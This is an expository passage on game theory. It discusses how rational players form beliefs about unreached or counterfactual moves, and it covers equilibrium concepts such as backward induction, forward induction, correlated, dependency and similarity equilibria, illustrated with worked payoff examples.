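One could object that players who can detect and respond to each other's choices are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. William Harper, whom Bonanno cites along with Stalnaker, held that a payoff matrix represents the players' choices as causally independent. If Column can learn of Row's switch and change his own choice, the players are moving in sequence, and a matrix that gives each player only two strategies omits most of their game.

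Halpern and Pass considered modelling the leaks as extra moves and decided against it. The modeller would have to specify the probability of every leak and how players respond to leaks and to suspicions without a leak. Each response could leak in turn, so a strategy would have no fixed length. It would also be unclear what it means to "intend" to cooperate if a player may revise her choice at any point. Using counterfactual beliefs avoids these problems because it leaves the original matrix unchanged and adds only the players' beliefs about a switch.

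This is a good reason to prefer their method, but it does not fully answer the objection. If information does leak from the firms' boardrooms, the critic is right that the matrix omits something important. The beliefs about switches then conveniently summarize a larger game, in which CDT can recommend cooperating simply because defecting has bad effects.

The objection is weaker if a player wrongly believes that something can leak. Two strangers at separate computers are playing exactly the game in the matrix. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into such experiments, where those beliefs are "arguably inappropriate". In support, they cite findings by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues that people overestimate how well others can read them, and that liars overestimate how easily others detect their lies. Capraro and Halpern's results hold whether or not the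 other player would really notice. Cooperating is then rational given what the player believes, but someone who knew that the cells were sealed would have an α of zero and should defect.

Experience may not correct the mistake. A cooperator who plays many strangers can learn how often they cooperate, so her β should become accurate. But α concerns what would happen if she intended to cooperate and then switched, and if she never switches, she never finds out whether anyone would have noticed.

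## Beliefs about moves that will never be made

When players move in turns, each can see what the other has done and respond to it. But a player makes only one of the moves open to her, and whether it was wise depends on how the other player would have responded to the rest. Neither can observe those responses, so both have to rely on beliefs about moves that nobody makes.

### A short centipede game

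In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives a version with three turns. Below, the players are Nina and Omar, and Nina's payoff comes first.

| Turn | Payoffs if the player stops | If the player continues |
|---|---|---|
| Nina's first | 1, 1 | Omar moves |
| Omar's | 0, 2 | Nina moves again |
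| Nina's last | 4, 1 | The game ends with 3, 3 |

Backward induction starts from the end of the game. At her last turn, Nina gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so she would stop. Omar can foresee this, so he would get 2 by stopping and 1 by continuing, and he would stop too. At her first turn, Nina therefore gets 1 by stopping and 0 by continuing. She stops at once and both players get 1, although they could have had 3 each.

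Now suppose that Nina continues. Omar expected a rational player to stop, so he needs an explanation. In *Epistemic Game Theory*, Pacuit and Roy (2012) offer two explanations for a game of this kind. Either she made a mistake, or she did not expect a rational response from him. Let x be his credence that she would continue again at her last turn. Continuing is then worth 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x to him, and stopping is worth 2, so he should continue if x is above one half.

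If Omar might react that way, Nina has a reason to surprise him. She gets 4 if he continues and she then stops, so if she thinks the probability that he would continue is above one quarter, continuing at her first turn is better than stopping. A perfectly rational Nina could therefore continue, hoping to seem irrational. The argument from backward induction leaves out this possibility because it assumes that Omar would still expect rational choices from her after the surprise.

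Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, rejects that assumption. He argues that players who begin with a common belief in one another's rationality can rationally depart from backward induction if that belief need not last throughout the game. He also shows that, in the game he studies, the belief could not last through every possible sequence of moves. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists Ken Binmore and Robert Stalnaker among those who concluded that the standard models of such games are incomplete.

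### Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's example

The best-known defence of backward induction is a theorem from Robert Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). It covers games of perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. Aumann calls players substantively rational if they would choose rationally at each of their turns, including turns that the game never reaches. A choice is rational if the player does not know of another strategy that would give them a higher payoff from that point on. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the players' substantive rationality is common knowledge at the start, they follow backward induction.

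In the centipede game, Nina is rational, so she would stop at her last turn. Omar knows this, so he would stop at his. Nina knows that he knows it, so she stops at once. In *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, Capretta used the proof checker Coq to prove the theorem that common knowledge of rationality leads to this outcome. The dispute is about whether the theorem's assumptions capture what rational players should believe.

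Critics complain that Aumann's argument relies on what would happen if Nina continued, even though her continuing would show that rationality was not common knowledge. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) says he thinks this objection is unsound, but he also gives a second proof that avoids it. This proof assumes common knowledge only that players choose rationally at turns the game actually reaches. If the latest turn the game could reach under this assumption were not the first, the player who moved just before it would know that the game was about to end, and would have done better to stop. So the game must end at the first turn.

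The second proof does not require Omar to be rational at a turn he never gets, so it leaves open what he would do if Nina surprised him. Nina needs to know that to judge her alternative. The proof also depends on the payoffs of the centipede game. In other games, common knowledge of this weaker kind of rationality does not guarantee backward induction.

Stalnaker used a game in which backward induction gives the best result for both players:

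| Turn | Payoffs if the player stops | If the player continues |
|---|---|---|
| Nina's first | 2, 2 | Omar moves |
| Omar's | 1, 1 | Nina moves again |
| Nina's last | 0, 0 | The game ends with 3, 3 |

Under backward induction, both players always continue and get 3. But suppose both know that Nina will stop at once. Omar also knows that she would continue at her last turn if she had the chance. If she surprised him by continuing at her first turn, however, he would conclude that she makes irrational moves and that she would probably make another by stopping at her last turn. So he would stop and take 1. Nina knows how he would react, so she is right to stop and take 2.

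Omar thinks Nina would continue at her last turn, yet he would expect her to stop there if he saw her continue at her first. Stalnaker argues that such beliefs can be consistent, using an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone can believe that if Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, nobody would have. If she then learned that Shakespeare did not write it, she would conclude that someone else did. The first belief comes from imagining a change and the second from learning a fact, which is also how the two ways of thinking about a German nuclear weapon in 1944 differed.

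In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern recalls a 1998 conference where Aumann stated a theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, and Stalnaker then stated a theorem that it does not. Both theorems were correct, even though they seemed to use the same definitions. Halpern traces the difference to how Aumann and Stalnaker read the phrase "if the player were to reach this turn".

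Halpern's model uses a selection function, like the one for simultaneous games, to pick out the closest state in which the game reaches a given turn. The function has to meet three conditions:

1. The game does reach the turn in the state it picks.
2. If the game already reaches the turn in the actual state, it picks the actual state.
3. The players' strategies from that turn on are the same in both states.

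These conditions determine what Nina would do at her last turn but not what Omar would believe about it, so Stalnaker's example satisfies them. Halpern adds a fourth condition, that after a surprise Omar would consider possible about the rest of the game only what he already considers possible. With this condition, common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction. In Stalnaker's game, Omar is sure beforehand that Nina would continue at her last turn, so he would have to remain sure after the surprise.

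Halpern's result does not settle whether a rational player has to meet the fourth condition. Omar would have just learned that he was wrong about Nina's first move, so forbidding him to doubt anything else about her plans seems too strict. Balkenborg and Winter show in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* that players need to know only that later choices will be rational, not that earlier ones were. Omar could then call Nina's first move a mistake and still follow backward induction, but only if he treated the mistake as no evidence about her next move.

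Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, questions Stalnaker's example because Omar's change of belief may not be plausible. Nina gives up a certain 2 by continuing, and she can gain only if she later continues again and gets 3. Omar should stop only if his credence that she would continue again is below one third. He is free to believe that she would give up 3 for nothing, but most people would find it more natural to think that she continued in order to get the 3.

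### Slips, types and plans

The simplest explanation of an unexpected move is that the player's hand slipped. Reinhard Selten built this idea into his trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in 1975. Every player has a small chance of making any available move by accident, and slips at different turns are independent. The players' strategies must be best replies to one another for some pattern of slips, even as the chances of slipping shrink towards zero. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) links this equilibrium to common knowledge that players are rational throughout the game, not just at its start.

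In the first centipede game, Omar has a credence of 0.01 that Nina would continue at her last turn, because there is a 1% chance of a slip. Continuing is then worth 1.02 to him, so he stops and takes 2, as in backward induction. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) uses a related concept called backward rationalizability, in which players expect rational choices in the rest of the game even after an irrational move.

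The assumption that slips are independent is hard to maintain after repeated surprises. Suppose that in a longer centipede game, Omar thinks Nina slips 1% of the time, but also thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that she always continues. After one surprise, a slip is still about 10,000 times as likely as Nina being someone who always continues. After three, the two explanations are equally likely, and after four, it is 100 times as likely that she always continues.

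Slips by different people may be connected too. Suppose Pia expects two other players to follow a plan, and learns only that at least one of them has not. If each slips independently 1% of the time, the probability that both slipped is about 0.5%. But Bonanno (2021) argues in *Rational play in games* that Pia may reasonably believe both departed from the plan, because something she has not observed may have influenced them both. He applies Aumann's point about the two players from the same business school to games played in turns.

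A second approach treats the surprise as evidence about what type of player Nina is. Suppose that one Nina in ten enjoys continuing and always does so, while the others have the payoffs in the first table. In equilibrium, an ordinary Nina continues at her first turn with probability 1/9. Omar therefore sees Nina continue 20% of the time, and half of those moves come from the type who always continues, which makes stopping and continuing equally good for him. He continues with probability 1/4, which makes an ordinary Nina indifferent as well. A small chance of an unusual type thus leads ordinary players to imitate it sometimes.

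A third approach is to assume that the surprising move was part of a rational plan and work out what the plan could be. Game theorists call this forward induction. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, illustrate it with a game like the following (the payoffs are added here). Nina can go home with 2, or enter a game in which she and Omar separately choose opera or boxing. If both choose opera, she gets 3 and he gets 1. If both choose boxing, she gets 1 and he gets 3. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

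If Nina expects Omar to choose boxing, she should go home. This outcome is an equilibrium, and it survives if Omar would treat her entering as a slip and still expect her to choose boxing. Under forward induction, he should instead reason that she gave up 2 to enter, while boxing could bring her at most 1. If she is rational, she must intend to choose opera, so he should choose opera too. Nina can foresee this, so she enters and gets 3.

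Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe this reasoning in terms of strong belief. A player strongly believes something if she is certain of it at the start and remains certain as long as the moves she sees are consistent with it. Suppose Omar begins by believing that Nina is rational and that she expects him to choose boxing. These two beliefs imply that she will go home, so if she enters, he has to drop one of them. Forward induction works if he keeps believing that she is rational. If he gives that up, he can still expect boxing, and the equilibrium in which she goes home survives.

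Players can also apply strong belief to one another's reasoning by crediting the other player with the most sophisticated thinking that fits the moves so far. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that this leads to the backward induction outcome in every game of perfect information where no player is indifferent between two endings. So forward induction can support the same outcome as Aumann's theorem, even if Omar's beliefs change after a surprise.

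The outcome can be the same even when players' beliefs about unreached turns are different. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use a game of Reny's to show this:

| Turn | Payoffs if the player stops |
|---|---|
| Nina's first | 3, 0 |
| Omar's first | 1, 2 |
| Nina's second | 2, 1 |
| Omar's second | 0, 3 |
| (nobody stops) | 4, 0 |

By backward induction, each player would stop at every turn. If Nina continued at her first turn, Omar would expect her to stop at her second, so he would take 2 immediately. By forward induction, he would notice that she had given up 3 and would get only 2 by stopping at her second turn. Her move makes sense only if she hopes for 4, so he should expect her to continue again. He would therefore continue at his first turn and take 3 at his second. Nina gets 1 if Omar stops at his first turn and nothing if he stops at his second, so either way she does best to stop at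 once and take 3.

Which approach is right may depend on the players. Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, holds that whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's beliefs and the player's policy for revising them. He thinks players have to decide whether a surprising move was an isolated mistake or a sign of how the other player will move later, and that theorists should not decide this for them. This seems reasonable, since a move that looks like a slip in a hurried game between beginners may look like a plan in a game between experts. But it means that the rules and payoffs are often not enough to predict what rational players will do.

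### Beer and quiche

In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps devised a game that shows how much can depend on the explanation of an unexpected move. Nina is tough with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only she knows which. She has beer or quiche for breakfast. Omar sees her choice and decides whether to challenge her to a duel. Nina prefers beer if she is tough and quiche if she is weak. She gets 1 for having the breakfast she prefers and 2 for avoiding a duel. Omar gets 1 if he fights her when she is weak or leaves her alone when she is tough, and 0 otherwise.

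| | Omar fights | Omar does not fight |
|---|---|---|
| Tough Nina has beer | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Tough Nina has quiche | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Weak Nina has beer | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Weak Nina has quiche | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

In one equilibrium, both types of Nina have beer. Omar learns nothing from this, so he still thinks she is tough with probability 0.9 and does not fight. If she had quiche, he would think she was probably weak and would fight. A weak Nina gets 2 from beer and would get 1 from quiche, so she has beer.

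In another equilibrium, both types have quiche and Omar would fight anyone who had beer. A tough Nina gets 2 from having quiche and would get only 1 from having beer, so she has quiche. This equilibrium requires Omar to have a credence of at least 0.5 that a beer drinker is weak, which seems odd because tough people prefer beer. But nobody has beer in this equilibrium, so he never sees any evidence against his belief.

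If Omar thinks that beer would be a slip, his response depends on how often each type slips. If both types slip equally often, he should still think Nina is tough with probability 0.9, and he should not fight. A tough Nina would then switch to beer, so quiche would no longer be an equilibrium. But if weak types slip at least nine times as often as tough types, his credence that a beer drinker is weak is at least 0.5, and he can fight. Selten's definition allows any ratio between the two rates, so it does not rule out the quiche equilibrium.

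Even if Omar treats the surprise as evidence of Nina's type, he still needs a reason to associate beer with one type or the other. Cho and Kreps supplied one with their intuitive criterion, a form of forward induction. In the quiche equilibrium, a weak Nina gets 3 and could get at most 2 by having beer, while a tough Nina gets 2 and could get 3. Only a tough Nina could gain by switching, so Omar should conclude that a beer drinker is tough and leave her alone. This gives a tough Nina a reason to switch, so the quiche equilibrium fails the criterion.

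The beer equilibrium passes. A tough Nina gets 3 from beer and could get at most 2 from quiche, while a weak Nina gets 2 from beer and could get up to 3 from quiche. Omar should therefore take quiche as a sign that Nina is weak, as the equilibrium requires.

The intuitive criterion assumes more than Nina's rationality. Cho and Kreps acknowledged, in a passage that Battigalli and Siniscalchi quote, that it relies heavily on common knowledge of the equilibrium and treats a departure as "a conscious attempt to break that equilibrium". Suppose a weak Nina wrongly thought that Omar would fight anyone who had quiche and nobody who had beer. She would expect 2 from beer and 1 from quiche, so beer would be her rational choice. When Omar sees her with a beer, he can still believe she is rational if he concludes that she is tough, or that she is weak and did not know what he would do. The criterion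 excludes the second possibility. That is reasonable if people have played the game many times and everyone knows how Omar responds to quiche, but less so if they are playing for the first time.

### When players disagree about an unreached move

Players learn from experience only about the moves that people make. In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined self-confirming equilibrium to allow for this. Each player's strategy has to be best given her beliefs, and her beliefs have to be correct about everything that happens during play. Her beliefs can be wrong about what would happen if someone made a different move, and two players can have different beliefs about it.

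Bonanno presents their example with three players. Nina moves first and can continue or quit. If she continues, Omar has the same choice. If both continue, the game ends. If either quits, Pia chooses left or right without knowing who quit. Each cell gives the payoffs of Nina, Omar and Pia in that order.

| | Pia chooses left | Pia chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Nina quits | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 1 |
| Omar quits | 0, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
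| Both continue | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |

Suppose Nina is sure that Pia would choose left, and Omar is sure that she would choose right. Each expects to get nothing by quitting, so they both continue and get 1. At least one of them is wrong about Pia, but neither finds out because she never gets to move.

No Nash equilibrium leads to this result, because in a Nash equilibrium Nina and Omar respond to the same strategy of Pia's. If Pia would choose left with probability p, quitting is worth 3(1 − p) to Nina and 3p to Omar. Nina therefore continues only if p is at least 2/3, and Omar continues only if p is at most 1/3, so no value of p satisfies both conditions.

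Pia benefits from the disagreement, since she gets 2 when both continue and at most 1 otherwise. If the others asked her what she would do, she would do best not to answer. Bonanno doubts that a theory of rational play needs an answer to that question. Pia should choose left if she thinks Omar quit and right if she thinks Nina did, so her rationality does not determine her choice. Bonanno proposes describing only what rational players actually do and the beliefs they act on.

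That is enough to explain why Nina and Omar continue, but what Pia would do still matters to them if they might play again. Suppose Nina is 90% sure that Pia would choose left, and thinks Pia would make the same choice every time. If Nina quits once to find out, she can expect 0.3 from that round instead of 1, a loss of 0.7. If Pia chooses right, Nina can quit in every later round and gain an extra 2 each time. There is a 10% chance of this, so the expected gain is 0.2 per later round, and quitting to find out is worthwhile only if at least four more rounds will follow.

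## Equilibrium when players' choices are correlated

Nina and Omar both continue because they disagree about what Pia would do, and no Nash equilibrium allows them both to continue. Players who agree about everything can also end up outside Nash equilibrium if they think their choices are correlated. In a Nash equilibrium each player chooses independently, so a player who learns what she is about to do learns nothing about the others' choices. Several other kinds of equilibrium drop the independence assumption, and they differ in what a player holds fixed when she compares the act she is about to do with an alternative.

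### Correlated equilibrium

Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, and each can yield or insist on going first. (The payoffs are ones Aumann used; the story is added here.)

| | Column yields | Column insists |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row insists | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one driver yields and the other insists. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of about 4.67.

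A mediator can improve on this with four cards. On two cards both drivers yield, on one only Row yields, and on one only Column yields. The mediator draws a card and tells each driver only that driver's instruction. If Row hears "yield", the card is one of three, and Column yields on two of them. Row then expects 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 4.67 from yielding and 2/3 × 7 = 4.67 from insisting, so she has no reason to disobey. If she hears "insist", she knows that Column will yield, so she gets 7 by insisting and would get 6 by yielding. The same holds for Column, and each driver averages 5.25.

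In general, let p be a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of acts. It is a correlated equilibrium if, for every act a that the mediator might recommend to Row and every other act a′,

Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a) × u(a′, b)

where b ranges over Column's acts, and if the same holds for Column. The probabilities are the same on both sides. Hearing the recommendation tells Row something about Column, but deciding to disobey it tells her nothing more.

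A mediator in a correlated equilibrium never recommends a strictly dominated act. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −2, mutual defection gives each −5, and a lone defector gets −1 while the cooperator gets −10. Suppose a mediator tells both players to cooperate with probability 0.7, and recommends each of the other three combinations with probability 0.1. If Row is told to cooperate, her credence that Column will cooperate is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Obeying gives her an expected payoff of 0.875 × (−2) + 0.125 × (−10) = −3. Defecting gives her 0.875 × (−1) + 0.125 × (−5) = −1.5, so she disobeys. She would disobey whatever her credence was, and so would Column, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

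Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, proves that any solution concept other than correlated equilibrium must either allow dominated acts in some games or violate at least one of several further conditions. One of these conditions is that adding an exact duplicate of an act makes no real difference. Another is that a distribution acceptable in each of two games is also acceptable when a lottery decides which of them the players face.

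### Dependency equilibrium

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn wanted to show that cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma could be rational, and he thought correlated equilibrium had the wrong kind of dependence for this. In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), he says that he had thought of his alternative 24 years earlier but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense.

In a dependency equilibrium, each player evaluates every act by the probabilities conditional on that act, as in Jeffrey's formula for EDT. If every act has a positive probability, the condition for Row is that, for all acts a and a′,

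Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

and Column has to meet the same condition. Since it holds in both directions, all of a player's acts must have the same value.

The distribution that failed as a correlated equilibrium passes this test. Row defects with probability 0.2, and Column cooperates in half of those cases.

| Act and how Row evaluates it | Credence that Column cooperates | Value |
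|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.875 | −3 |
| Defect, as in correlated equilibrium | 0.875 | −1.5 |
| Defect, as in dependency equilibrium | 0.5 | −3 |

Cooperating and defecting are both worth −3 to Row, and the distribution is symmetric, so the same is true for Column.

If Row is certain to cooperate, the probability that Column cooperates given that she defects is undefined, because it involves dividing by zero. Spohn's full definition avoids this by approaching p through distributions that rule nothing out. A distribution p is a dependency equilibrium if there is a sequence of distributions p₁, p₂, and so on, each giving every combination a positive probability, that converges to p, and for every act a with positive probability in p and every act a′,

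lim Σ pᵣ(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ lim Σ pᵣ(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

with the same condition for Column.

Suppose that both players defect with probability ε, that each outcome in which only one player defects has probability ε², and that both cooperate otherwise. If Row defects, Column cooperates with probability ε/(1 + ε). As ε shrinks to zero, the value of defecting approaches −5 and the value of cooperating approaches −2. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

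A different sequence would change the result. If each mixed pair had probability ε and mutual defection only ε/9, Column would cooperate nine times in ten when Row defected, and defecting would be worth −1.4. Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists. The sequence in effect specifies what Row believes would accompany her defection, which she is sure not to choose, and nothing she observes in equilibrium can contradict that belief.

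The definition does exclude some outcomes. Row cannot be certain to cooperate while Column is certain to defect, because she would get −10, whereas she would expect at least −5 from defecting, whatever her beliefs.

### How many there are

This Prisoner's Dilemma has one Nash equilibrium and infinitely many dependency equilibria. If the players are in symmetric positions, their expected payoff can be anything from −5 to −2, and each payoff requires particular conditional probabilities.

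| Expected payoff | Chance Column cooperates if Row does | Chance Column cooperates if Row defects | Chance that Row cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 62.5% (in the limit) | 0% | 0% |
| −4 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| −3 | 87.5% | 50% | 80% |
| −2 | 100% | 75% (in the limit) | 100% |

In other equilibria, the players' expected payoffs differ. Suppose both cooperate with probability 5/9, only Row cooperates with probability 3/9, and both defect with probability 1/9. Row then expects −5 whether she cooperates or defects, and Column expects −2 either way. Row does no better than under mutual defection, although she cooperates with probability 8/9.

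If a mediator tosses a coin to choose between two correlated equilibria, the result is another correlated equilibrium. This is not always true of dependency equilibria. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both dependency equilibria, but an even chance of each is not, because cooperating would be worth −2 and defecting −5. So a player who faces an exact copy of herself and thinks she is equally likely to cooperate or defect is not in equilibrium. By the standards of EDT, she has a reason to cooperate.

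The equations for dependency equilibria multiply probabilities together, and Spohn complained that the equilibria were messy to compute. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, studied the equations with algebraic geometry. They proved that if the payoffs have no special coincidences, the solutions form a single connected family of known dimension. For two players with two acts each, the family is a curve of degree four, and for three players with two acts each, it has four dimensions. Such games have only finitely many Nash equilibria. The Nash equilibria in which every act has a positive probability are exactly the points of the family at which the players choose independently. In a version of the centipede game, they found a surface of dependency equilibria that give every combination of strategies a positive probability, but no Nash equilibria of that kind.

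These results cover complex solutions as well as real ones, but only real numbers between 0 and 1 can be probabilities. Portakal and Windisch proved that, in games without special coincidences, the real solutions have the same dimension as the complex ones. How many of the real solutions are probabilities depends on the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the curve splits into two simpler curves, one containing the symmetric equilibria in the table and the other the unequal ones. Portakal and Windisch also count as equilibria the two outcomes in which one player is certain to cooperate and the other to defect, because their definition, unlike Spohn's, lets the approximating sequence contain numbers that are not probabilities.

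### Similarity equilibrium

A joint distribution is a lot for a player to know. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, replace it with a single number b, in a model meant to capture how language models reason when they learn how similar they are to another player. The model applies to symmetric games, in which the players have the same acts and payoffs. Suppose both players use strategy s and one of them considers switching to s′. She thinks the other will switch with her with probability b and will otherwise stay with s. Both using s is a similarity equilibrium if, for every s′,

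u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s)

So b is the probability that the other player joins a change of strategy, which is different from the probability that the two choices match.

In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who leaves mutual cooperation expects −5b − (1 − b) = −1 − 4b, which is no better than the −2 from staying if b is at least 1/4. A player who leaves mutual defection expects −2b − 10(1 − b) = −10 + 8b, which is no better than the −5 from staying if b is at most 5/8. Only mutual defection is stable when b is below 1/4, and only mutual cooperation is stable when b is above 5/8. Between these values both are stable, so a pair with b = 0.5 could remain in whichever pattern they started with.

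The two thresholds also appear at the ends of the table of dependency equilibria. When both players are sure to cooperate, defecting becomes as good as cooperating if Column would still cooperate 75% of the time and defect too the other 25%. This threshold of 1/4 is also the detection probability that a translucent player needs if she is sure Column will cooperate. The arithmetic is the same, but a translucent player thinks her switch would cause Column to change, whereas here a switch is only evidence that he is changing too. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a causal decision theorist who sees the similarity as mere correlation would still defect.

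The gap between the thresholds depends on the payoffs. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Both thresholds are then 1/2. If each player instead gets 5 for mutual cooperation and a lone defector gets 6, both thresholds fall to 1/5.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers claim between $2 and $100, and the lower claimant gains a $2 bonus at the other's expense. Similarity sustains high claims less easily here than translucency does. If both claim $100, a traveller who undercuts by a dollar gets $101 if the other stays put and $99 if he undercuts too, so $100 is stable only if b, the probability that he makes the same switch, is at least 0.5. Translucent travellers needed a detection probability of only about 1%, because each expected anyone who noticed her undercutting to drop to $2, whereas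 a similar traveller drops only as far as she does. If both claim $2, a player who switches to $100 expects $100b, so $2 is stable only if b is at most 0.02. When b is below 0.5, undercutting is also profitable at every claim in between, so no similarity equilibrium exists for b between 0.02 and 0.5.

Kundu and colleagues also give a game that has no equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1. It resembles rock-paper-scissors, except that both players get 1 when they match, while a winner gets 2 and a loser gets −2. If both play rock, switching to paper gives an expected payoff of 2(1 − b) + b = 2 − b, which is more than 1. If both play at random, each expects 1/3, and switching to rock raises this because the other player may switch to rock too. Finite games always have a Nash equilibrium if players can randomise, so losing that guarantee is a real drawback of summarising the dependence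 in one number.

Similarity equilibrium reduces to Nash equilibrium at b = 0. At b = 1, each player uses the strategy that is best if everyone uses it. Kundu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium of a two-player game falls short of this best common result by more than (1 − b) times the difference between the game's highest and lowest payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this difference is 9, so the shortfall at b = 0.9 is at most 0.9.

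### Kantian and evidential equilibrium

The case b = 1 is close to the Kantian equilibrium that the economist John Roemer proposed in 2010. Like Hofstadter's superrational players, a Kantian player asks which act she would want everyone to take, so she cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria: Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, treat Kantian equilibria as a special case of dependency equilibria. For single acts, if the chance that the others do the same as a player approaches 1 whichever act she considers, the value of each act approaches what she would get if everyone did it. The best common act is therefore a dependency equilibrium. They object to the moral character of Roemer's idea. They think expecting others to act as one does oneself is a natural psychological tendency that needs no moral rule behind it.

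The connection is less direct if the best common plan is to randomise. In the version of Hofstadter's dilemma where a lone defector gets $10, superrational players cooperate with probability 2/3. If they randomise independently, a player who ends up cooperating expects $2, and one who ends up defecting expects $7. The acts have different values, so this is not a dependency equilibrium over the two acts. It can be one if the players choose probabilities instead of acts, and Treutlein extended Spohn's definition to continuous choices partly to allow for this.

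Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami's evidential equilibrium (2015) is meant to describe people more than to advise them. Each player treats her own act as a sign of what like-minded players will do, which al-Nowaihi and Dhami regard as a heuristic or bias. If Row and Column each expect their choices to match nine times in ten, both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Their choices then match every time, so their beliefs were slightly wrong, which is acceptable in a theory of biased reasoning. In a consistent evidential equilibrium, the players' beliefs about one another are correct. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus call this the closest relative of their own concept, though they do not accept that players in a dependency equilibrium are less than fully rational.

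### Embedded equilibrium and learning

None of this explains how players would arrive at the right beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents are uncertain about their own policies as well as their surroundings, define equilibria that such agents can learn. A set of policies and beliefs is a subjective embedded equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

1. Each agent's policy is best by its own beliefs, including what its acts indicate about the others.
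2. Each agent's predictions agree with what actually happens.

In an embedded equilibrium proper, the agents also assess their alternatives by the true similarities between them and not just by their own opinions.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that in a repeated game, players who update by Bayes' rule and treat their own choices as independent of the others' eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove a similar result for their agents, assuming that everyone sees all past moves, that each agent starts with some credence in the world it is actually in, and that no agent ever rules out one of its own acts. Under these assumptions, for any margin of error there is a time after which the agents are very probably in a subjective embedded equilibrium, with predictions accurate to within that margin.

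In the main example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each starts with credence α that the other is an exact copy and credence 1 − α that the other follows an unrelated policy. With payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, an agent cooperates once its credence that the other is a copy exceeds 1/2.

Suppose α is 0.2 and each agent thinks an unrelated policy has a 10% chance of defecting forever and otherwise is as likely to cooperate as to defect in each round. Both agents defect at first because their credence that they face a copy is below 1/2. A copy was certain to match them for the first three rounds, while an unrelated policy would have done so with probability 0.1 + 0.9/8 = 0.2125. Their credence in a copy is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2125) = 0.54, so both cooperate from the fourth round on. If α were below 1/11, however, they would defect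 forever, since the possibility of an unrelated player who always defects would keep their credence in a copy below 1/2.

Both results are subjective embedded equilibria, so the theorem does not imply that similar agents learn to cooperate. It also does not guarantee that their beliefs are correct about actions they have stopped taking. Agents that always cooperate get no new evidence about what would accompany a defection, just as Nina and Omar never find out what Pia would choose.

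### Too many equilibria

Spohn proved that a pair of acts is a dependency equilibrium if it gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the Nash equilibrium gives each traveller $2. Every pair of equal claims is therefore a dependency equilibrium, and so is a claim of $100 against a claim of $4, which pays $2 and $6 respectively. Treutlein extends the result to games in which players are unsure of one another's values. Dependency equilibrium allows so many outcomes that it predicts very little.

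Some dependency equilibria are also bad for the players. Suppose two people each show one side of a coin, and Column wins 1 if the sides match while Row wins 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, which is also the only correlated equilibrium, both choose at random and each wins half the time. But matching every time is also a dependency equilibrium. Row then always loses, yet neither side is better for her, because Column shows whichever side she does. If she could toss her coin without Column's choice following the result, she would win half the time.

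One response is to consider only the equilibria that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. Spohn finds these the most interesting, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma mutual cooperation is at least as good for both players as any other dependency equilibrium. Often, though, several equilibria pass this test and the players rank them differently. Treutlein suggests that they could settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a compromise. Treutlein also proves that this solution is a dependency equilibrium if the players would otherwise be in a Nash equilibrium. Players who cannot communicate would still have to choose the same solution independently.

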